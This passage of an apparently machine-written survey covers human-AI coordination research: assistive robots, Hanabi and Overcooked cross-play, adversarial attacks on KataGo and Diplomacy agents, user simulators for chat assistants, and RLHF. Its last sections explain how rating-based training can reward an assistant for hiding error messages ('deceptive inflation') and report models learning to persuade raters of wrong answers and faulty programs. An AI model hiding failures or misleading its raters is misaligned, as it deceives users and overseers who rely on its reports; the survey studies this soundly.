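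Robots that physically assist patients also face this problem. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) simulated a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that scratches an itch for a patient with limited movement. Only the patient knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer it from her movements. The researchers divided the patient's arm into four parts, trained the robot on patients with itches in three of them, and tested it on patients with itches in the fourth. They compared a standard recurrent network with one that also learned to predict the patient's next movement. The table gives rewards on a normalized scale.

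| Simulated patients | Standard network: familiar, then unfamiliar | Network that predicts movements: familiar, then unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.79, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.48 |
| Itches anywhere on the arm | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.49 |
| Anywhere, with three levels of activity | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.25 |

In the simplest task, the standard network lost two thirds of its reward with unfamiliar patients. Learning to predict patients' movements halved that drop, probably because predicting someone's movements requires the robot to represent how she differs from other people. In the hardest task, the standard network's drop was tiny, but only because it already did badly with familiar patients. A small drop is therefore not evidence that a policy is good.

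He and colleagues also let the robot keep learning from each new patient's movements for the equivalent of 150 seconds. This raised the score in the simplest task only from 0.48 to 0.51. The methods differed less in a bathing task, where the robot had to clean a patch on the forearm. Even with a poor model of the patient, a robot that merely keeps contact with her arm can succeed at this task if she turns the arm to help.

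These scores compare robots with one another, not with having no robot, so they cannot show whether a robot harmed an unfamiliar patient or only failed to help. To create the simulated patients, He and colleagues trained each one together with a robot on a shared reward, and they say that nobody has a systematic way to generate realistic human movement. They also warn that the robot has no safe policy to fall back on and would probably fail with a patient who acted against it.

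### Partners with different conventions

A designer can avoid modelling people by training a policy with copies of itself (*self-play*). But the copies can develop private conventions, like the first section's example of a catalogue number spelled out in blocks.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited number of hints about colour and rank. The researchers trained 12 agents independently with the same self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

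Their remedy, *Other-Play*, makes arbitrary codes useless during training. Because the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, the training program relabels them at random for each player. A code that depends on one particular colour then fails as often in training as it would with a stranger. In a simpler game, two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. A policy trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, which scores 1 with a copy but averages about 0.11 with a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random. A policy trained with Other-Play pulls the tenth lever, the only one that both players can single out, and scores 0.9 with a copy or with a stranger trained the same way.

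In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the score between independently trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which cards were playable raised it further to 22.07, while their score with copies of themselves stayed at 24.06. The gain depended on the partner. In the three-player game, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with other Other-Play agents, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players.

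Cross-play between runs of one method can therefore expose a bad policy, but a high score doesn't show that a policy is good. Hu and colleagues' self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, but averaged 9.15 in a small test with 20 people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual test is also too easy because all the agents run the same code. They trained Other-Play agents for the memory game Yokai with 11 versions of the program. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Differences in code hardly mattered, but all of these agents still followed the same learning rule, which people do not follow.

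Cross-play scores improved greatly in 2026. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues tested agents in six kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked V2 (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, 2026). In four of the kitchens, independently trained self-play agents had negative average scores together, which is worse than standing still. Chirra and colleagues instead asked language models to write a policy as a program that would work with independently written partners. The models could test each draft only with copies of itself. In one kitchen, self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves but −81 with others. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies and 172 with others in the same kitchen.

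The result shows that self-play testing need not produce private codes when the designer, here a language model, has a different goal. Separate sessions of the same model wrote the programs and may share habits that a stranger lacks, although the programs also worked with those written by other models. Chirra and colleagues treat success between independent runs as necessary but not sufficient for working with people.

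### Diplomacy among human-like players

Conventions also matter in games where players compete. In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe and can make progress only by supporting one another's moves. Researchers often use a version in which players submit their orders simultaneously without talking first. If a player supports an attack that its ally does not make, the support is wasted.

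Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average score is 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from records of human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. When two versions of DORA were trained separately, one copy of either version scored between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other. Each version played well only with players that shared its conventions. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to Diplomacy, because players may also cooperate with their opponents.

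The pattern held with human players. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a 200-game tournament in which one agent played with six people in each game. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. One version of a new agent, Diplodocus, scored 27% and ranked first, and another scored 26% and ranked third.

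Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. For a player with policy $\pi$, expected reward $u(\pi)$ and imitation policy $\tau$, the training maximizes

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies. A large $\lambda$ gives a player who acts from habit, and a small one a player who mostly calculates. Diplodocus assumes that the others are a mixture of such players, while it plays with a small $\lambda$ itself. Its model of people is thus partly descriptive and partly normative, like the builders in Minecraft that combined imitation with planning. A third agent, the best response to pure imitations of people, scored 23%. With standard errors of four points and 50 games per agent, the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus is better than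 this simpler agent, but both did much better than DORA.

### Searching for a policy's weaknesses

Unlike the simulated partners described so far, a hostile opponent tries to make the policy fail. Researchers imitate one by freezing the policy and training a second policy, the attacker, to beat it. The frozen policy is then part of the attacker's environment, so researchers can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a best response to it.

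Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied hostile opponents in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to cross a line that a blocker defends. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while a blocker trained to beat this particular runner won 86%. The second blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner, which had never seen such an opponent, lost its balance. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, this attack stopped working, but the runner did worse against normal blockers.

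Much stronger policies have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They were not good at Go, and won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

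Training KataGo against such attacks did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of the same attack. A defence that stops one attacker may therefore leave the policy vulnerable to others.

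### Why approximate equilibrium play can lose

The zero-sum guarantee does not protect KataGo, because its training only approximates an equilibrium. A policy that approximates an equilibrium can still lose badly. Suppose a solver for rock-paper-scissors leaves out paper. Rock is then the best choice, so the policy always plays it. The policy breaks even against a copy of itself, as an equilibrium policy for the full game would, but an opponent who plays paper wins every round. The policy is an equilibrium only of the smaller game, so the guarantee covers only opponents limited to rock and scissors.

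DORA has to take this kind of shortcut. A player in Diplomacy often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn, so a network proposes a short list and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the actions on it. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which France is strong except against two of Austria's possible actions. A random draw would find one of the two about once in a million tries, and an agent that overlooks both will treat France as safe.

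In a two-player version of Diplomacy between France and Austria, the program DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. Attackers trained against DORA then won 90.5% of their games, and still won 85.8% when it searched for additional actions during play. Attackers trained with a weaker method won only 77.0% against the original DORA. An attack therefore gives only a lower limit on how badly a policy can lose, and a failed attack may mean that the attacker was weak.

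In theory, an approximate solution has a guarantee too. If no opponent can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating from the equilibrium, the policy will come within $\delta$ of the exact value. But calculating $\delta$ requires the best response to the policy, which nobody can compute exactly in a game as large as Go or Diplomacy. Training shows that the policy holds up against the opponents it has faced, but this is little evidence that it would hold up against an opponent unlike any of them.

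### What a win rate of 97% measures

The attackers' success shows that KataGo's bad positions exist and that an opponent can reach them, but not how often they arise when nobody is trying to reach them. If one ordinary game in 100,000 leads to such a position, a tester who watches 1,000 ordinary games has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while an attacker who knows how to reach that position does so almost every time. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still lose nearly every game to a weak player with the right plan.

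The same reasoning applies to an assistant. The 3.95 points that the greedy learner lost are an average over her ordinary behaviour, so they estimate the harm to expect if real people resemble her. An attacker's win rate comes from a search for the worst case, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet that case. That frequency can also change. Once experts could carry out the attack on KataGo by hand, its frequency depended on how many opponents wanted to win that way. A person who shares the assistant's reward has no such motive, but she may still reach the same situations by accident, and only records of people using the assistant can show how often.

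## Trials with people in cooperative games

Most records of people working with such policies come from two video games: Overcooked, in which a person and an AI agent cook together, and the Minecraft building game from the first section.

### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns the pair 20 points. The study used five kitchens:

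- *Cramped Room*, where the cooks easily bump into each other;
- *Asymmetric Advantages*, where each cook is better placed for a different job;
- *Coordination Ring*, where both have to walk around the ring in the same direction;
- *Forced Coordination*, where neither cook can serve a soup alone;
- *Counter Circuit*, where passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Some agents trained by self-play in each kitchen, so their policies were suited to a near-optimal partner with the same habits. Others trained with one another in a population of three. Carroll and colleagues also recorded about 16 games per kitchen between pairs of people and fitted one imitation model to each half of the recordings. A third kind of agent trained with one of these models as its partner, and the other model stood in for a real person.

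The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in for a human player. The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that stand-in did much better.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with an imitation of people scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Its average advantage was statistically significant. Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games in which people did not cooperate and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

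In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for her to deliver a soup from the top one. This failure is benign because each cook in that kitchen can make soup alone, so she loses the agent's help but can carry on.

In Coordination Ring, the agents expected traffic in one direction and kept walking into anyone who came the other way until that person stepped aside. If the collisions take up more of her time than the agent saves, the harm is undirected rather than adversarial, because she can end a collision by stepping aside and the agent gains nothing from blocking her. Nobody in the trial cooked alone, so it can't show how often the blocking outweighed the help. Carroll and colleagues put the score of one person working alone in this kitchen at roughly 150 points in 1,200 steps. At that rate, she would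 score 50 points, or two and a half soups, in a game as short as those in the trial, so a few long collisions could outweigh the agent's help.

The gap between the agents was smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned how each agent behaved and worked around it, which the stand-in could not do. If so, the scores understate the problem, since they don't measure the effort people put into adapting.

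Planning with an inaccurate imitation of people can also lead to low scores. In a further simulation, a planning program did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in. When it planned with the other imitation model, the pair often repeated the same moves until the game ended and earned little or nothing. The repetition continued because both players had been made deterministic to keep the calculation manageable. The low score is undirected harm if the stand-in could have cooked alone.

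### Training with varied partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) developed Fictitious Co-Play to avoid collecting recordings. The method trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A final agent then learns a best response to the whole pool. The different starting points give the agents different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the less-trained versions are less skilled.

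Including less skilled partners in training greatly improved the results. With an imitation of a person as partner, the final agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the team delivered 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0. This suggests that much of the damage in self-play comes from assuming a skilled partner, and not only from private conventions.

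Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with self-play agents, with agents from a jointly trained population, or with agents trained on an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others. One participant wrote that some partners moved around her or him, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

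Training an agent with varied partners does not protect people whose goals none of those partners share. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes, although onion soup would earn more points. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still adds onions to her tomatoes, and the mixed soup earns no points. This is undirected harm if she would have finished the tomato soup alone. The paper's proposed remedy is to add partners with different preferences to the training pool, even preferences that lower the score.

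Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this by training an agent on kitchens from a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ of them. They had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, neither of which the agent had seen. The agent scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in the test kitchen, but lower than E3T, which had also trained there, with a partner that sometimes acted at random.

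People still rated the new agent above E3T. They found it more adaptive and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues note that giving way or adapting to someone who plays badly can lower the score. An evaluation based on points alone would have favoured the agent that people liked less. They also took agents trained in a single kitchen and tested them in a different one. People found these the most frustrating partners. Such a failure is harmless only if the agent stays out of the way.

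Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a pool of partners across many kitchens, then trained a final agent with that pool, again across many kitchens. The final agent also learned to predict what would happen next. In a trial with 73 people, the agent scored higher than five others, four of which had trained in the test kitchens. People rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way.

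This agent also appears to estimate its partner's skill instead of assuming it. In one situation, the top pot needs one more onion and the right pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent puts its onion in the nearby right pot, apparently counting on the partner to add the last one. With a less skilled partner, it walks to the top pot and adds the last onion there, which ensures one soup.

Greater variety among partners doesn't explain the result by itself. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, Zhang and colleagues' pool scored 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play's scored 0.31, and the pool for CoMeDi, a method designed to produce partners with different conventions, scored 0.43. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an earlier trial with 25 people in which CoMeDi did well. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to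 beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

A pool of training partners built from random starting points can also miss conventions when there are many. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a game in which four agents must each reach a different destination, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with others trained independently by the same method. Kang and colleagues instead penalized the training partners for entering particular states, which forced them into different solutions. The resulting agents scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with independently trained ones.

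Other researchers try to make simulated partners more humanlike. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a partner-generating model first on simulated players and then on a small amount of human data. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives its partners humanlike limits on perception and movement. Its planned study with people will also test whether the agents that rank highest in cross-play rank highest with people, as the field has largely assumed.

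### A Minecraft assistant that cannot see the plan

Unlike the agents in these kitchens, which are given the scoring rules in advance, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft has to infer what earns points. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air). There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

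The assistant keeps a probability for each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers, because no computer could store a probability for every possible house. Its guesses can be good because the plans come from houses that people built, which share features such as walls and roofs. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the test houses separate from those used in training.

Their method, AssistanceZero, adapts the game-playing program AlphaZero. Before each action, the assistant imagines many ways the game might continue:

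1. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts the plan's contents at each location, the person's next action, and the total reward still to come. It also proposes actions for the assistant.
2. The assistant picks an action that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It then draws a likely human action from its predictions and works out the new arrangement of blocks.
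3. It estimates the reward. A block that is right with probability $p$ is worth $2p - 1$ on average. That is 0.4 if $p$ is 0.7, and −0.4 if $p$ is 0.3.
4. The network updates its predictions in light of the imagined human action, and the simulation continues from there. In this way the search takes into account what the assistant will learn by watching.
5. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search chose most often.

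The network learns from games with a simulated builder to predict both human actions and the plan, so how accurately it predicts real people depends on how realistic that builder is.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this task. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. A simulated builder needed 203 actions with this assistant and 200 without it, a small enough difference to count as a benign failure. One variant did undirected harm, because the pair completed only 62% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. Poor training caused this harm, since the variant's model of the builder was exactly right and most of the blocks it placed were wrong. With AssistanceZero, the same builder needed 158 actions and the pair completed 80% of the house.

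### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared people with the simulated builders from the first section, which follow eight models. Two maximize reward, one trained with PPO, which approximates Boltzmann choice, and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitate recordings of people building alone, recordings of people building with a human helper, or both sets of recordings. The last three combine each imitation model with a search for reward.

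The researchers used *cross-entropy* to measure how well each model predicted real people's actions. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Model of the builder | People building alone | People building with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 |
| Reward maximizer (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 |
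| Imitation (three models) | 1.89 to 2.13 | 1.99 to 2.15 |
| Imitation with search (three models) | 1.98 to 2.25 | 2.20 to 2.37 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 14%. A score of 6.85 corresponds to about one in 900, and 12.23 to one in 200,000. Guessing at random among the game's possible actions, of which there are a little over 20,000, would score about 9.9. The model closest to Boltzmann rationality therefore predicted people worse than chance, presumably because it gave high probabilities to efficient actions that people did not take.

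The models that combine imitation with search matched people's building speed partly by design. A setting controls how closely the model sticks to imitation. After five minutes, the simulated builder had finished 60% of the house with the lowest of three values, 44% with the middle value, and 36% with the highest. People had finished 42%, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the middle value.

They then trained one assistant for each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model, for 100 games per pair. The assistants trained on imitation with search did best, and those trained on the two reward maximizers did worst. Most pairs completed at least as much of the house as the builder did alone, and the builder took fewer actions. A wrong model therefore usually led to a benign failure, in which the assistant helped less than it could have.

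This comparison somewhat favours the models based on data. Six of the eight simulated builders came from the same recordings of five people, so an assistant trained on a reward maximizer faced mostly unfamiliar partners, while one trained on imitation with search faced many similar ones. Testing with real people would have been fairer, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not do this for the assistants trained on reward maximizers.

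### Sixteen people build a house

In the trial with people, the researchers used the AssistanceZero assistant trained on the model of a person that combined search with imitation of all the recordings. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. The order of these four conditions varied so that practice would not favour any of them, and the researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had.

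Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these averages, so AssistanceZero was clearly better than the imitation-trained assistant, but the size of its gap to the expert is uncertain. People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

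AssistanceZero still made mistakes, such as building walls too high. When the person broke one or two of the surplus blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. Participants singled out this ability to learn from corrections. The high walls were a benign failure. Participants described the imitation-trained assistant as no help at all, but this failure was benign too. That assistant had learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, after initial training on simulated builders, so its low rating is weak evidence against imitation in general.

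The trial shows that an assistant solved for a realistic model of people can help them with a goal it has to infer. It doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from the realistic model, because every participant used an assistant trained on the same model. The 2019 Overcooked trial comes closer to measuring this, because its agents differed mainly in the partners they had trained with. Training with an idealized partner lowered the score but didn't make cooperation impossible.

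### Cheap and visible mistakes

None of these trials reported an adversarial failure, but the games gave the agents little opportunity for one. The game program calculated the reward correctly, the person and the agent shared it, and the agent had no off switch to disable. Everyone still shared the reward when two people worked with one agent, as in some games of *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026).

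Mistakes in these games also did little harm. Strouse and colleagues paid participants 10 cents per soup, so a blocked corridor cost them very little. In Minecraft, people could easily spot wrong blocks by displaying the plan over the building site, and they could break a block with a single action. An assistant that manages someone's savings could make a mistake that the person notices only years later and cannot reverse. The error rate that was harmless in Minecraft might then leave that person worse off than having no assistant.

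The experimenters also told people what to cook or build, so nobody had to find out what they liked. An assistant therefore could not mistake a person's early guesses for settled preferences, as it can in the assistive bandit. The trials could not show what happens when someone changes her mind about a house halfway through building it.

The games were short, too. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly because the shorter games common in earlier studies gave agents less time to adapt to people. Four minutes may be long enough for a person to learn that an agent always walks clockwise, but not to stop checking its work or lose the skill to do the job alone.

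The samples were also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if none of 16 people encounters a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of users who would encounter one is 17%, and with 114 people it is 2.6%.

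## Language models trained on simulated users and human approval

In Overcooked and Minecraft, a program calculated the reward. No program can calculate how much a chat assistant has helped someone write a blog post, so developers of language models use ratings as the reward, which treats a person's approval as a measure of what is good for them. They also have a simulated user take the person's turns in practice conversations, which treats users as if they behaved like a cooperative language model playing the part of a user.

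### Practising with a language model that plays the user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several assistants from the same small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only the simulated user. The set-up resembles an assistance game because the simulated user has a goal hidden from the assistant, such as making a text more concise. Each sends up to five messages. Two other language models then score the assistant from 0 to 10 based on the conversation and the hidden goal, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

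The most common simulated user is a language model told to role-play as a person. Suh and colleagues compared this role-player with the same underlying model trained to predict what real users wrote in about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

After training with the role-player, the assistant's average score with it on new goals rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people and randomly assigned each of them to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant picked a topic from a list and wrote to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns, choosing the better reply at each turn. The conversation then continued from that reply.

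| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

The 20 points gained in training therefore made no detectable difference to people. Some participants found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, and thought it used too many bullet points. The failure is benign compared with the untrained assistant, since people got roughly what they would have got from that assistant and could ask for changes. The trial has no strict no-assistance baseline, because nobody wrote without an assistant.

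A larger automatic test gave similar results. WildBench contains 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the next reply. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one in 55.4% of these conversations. Starting the practice conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and giving the role-player personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 68.4%. Its advantage was largest in open-ended work like creative writing and was not significant in mathematics and programming, where success depends less on how the assistant deals with the user.

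Replacing the persona version's model with a newer one more than twice the size also produced no significant gain, whereas a larger fitted simulator raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a person.

### Where simulated users differ from people

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with, to find out whether it had adapted to one particular simulator. They fitted a second simulator to later WildChat conversations with different assistants and used it only for testing.

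| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-player. A difference appears only with the fitted simulators, which withhold information and phrase requests ambiguously, as people do. In a related comparison, the gap also widened as conversations went on, probably because small misunderstandings led to situations that the role-player had never produced in training.

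Cross-play thus identified the assistant that people would prefer, but it overstated the benefit of training. The assistant trained with the role-player gained 12 points when tested with the fitted simulator, but people did not prefer it to the untrained one. Unrealistic simulated users explain only part of this discrepancy. The rest may arise because the judges reward qualities that people care little about.

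In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles returns for a shop. On the same 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer, always with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose models than with people. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its messages as a customer, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong.

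Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at a time, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. If a feature appears at rate $m$ in the simulator's messages and $h$ in people's, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}$$

For GPT-4o's short messages this is $100 \times 2/30$, or about 7. The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

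UserLM-8B, the pattern for Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator, was fitted to real conversations but scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame its limited ability to follow complex instructions. Suh and colleagues expected this kind of problem, because people who chat freely with an assistant behave differently from customers with a booking to change. In a small test of whether better prompting could help, instructions based on the study's findings made some features more human but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

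Simulated users were also poor judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale, although it slightly underrated task success. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final database with the expected one, and people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. Either the check or the people could be wrong, because the check rejects valid alternatives and people may overlook mistakes.

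### What a rater cannot see

The second idealization underlies *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. This works well if people know what each output will do for them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of the outcome.

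In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can then try to install a toolkit worth another 10. The toolkit installation fails half the time, and a failure subtracts 5. If the assistant has suppressed error messages, a failure subtracts 1 more. The rater sees only the log. When the log shows only the driver installation, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. She therefore values this log at −2.

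| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the toolkit and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the toolkit and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best because it replaces a visible failure, worth −4, with a log that she values at −2. Training on her ratings therefore produces an assistant that hides errors, even though she already suspects it of doing so half the time. With these numbers, honest reporting would look best only if she suspected it of hiding errors more than five sixths of the time.

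Greater suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose that the toolkit installs only 10% of the time and that she is 90% sure a silent log conceals an error. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but she now estimates the value of this at −4.4. Trying the toolkit and reporting the likely failure is worth −2.5, and she estimates this correctly, so training favours it instead. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant sacrifices value to avoid looking worse than it is. They call the first failure *deceptive inflation*.

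They prove that one of the two must occur whenever training on such ratings leads away from the best policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its value as the rater sees it, and $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amounts by which she overestimates and underestimates the results. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

If the trained policy has a lower true value than the best policy but looks better to the rater, then $E^+ - E^-$, her overestimation minus her underestimation, must be larger for the trained policy. So she either overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a log that depends only on what happened, and a rater who is Boltzmann-rational given her beliefs, though real raters are probably less rational than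 that.

In the games where an assistant withheld information from a woman whose goals it shared, it did so for her benefit, but here the assistant gains from her false belief. If she knew exactly how often the policy hides errors, her average estimate would be correct and the gain would disappear.

A designer might instead correct the ratings for what the rater could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The algorithm found the best policy in every case except the one in the table. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings can show how the rater would value those two outcomes separately.

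### Persuading people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for such effects with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on earlier human judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming model earned its reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

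After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
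|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

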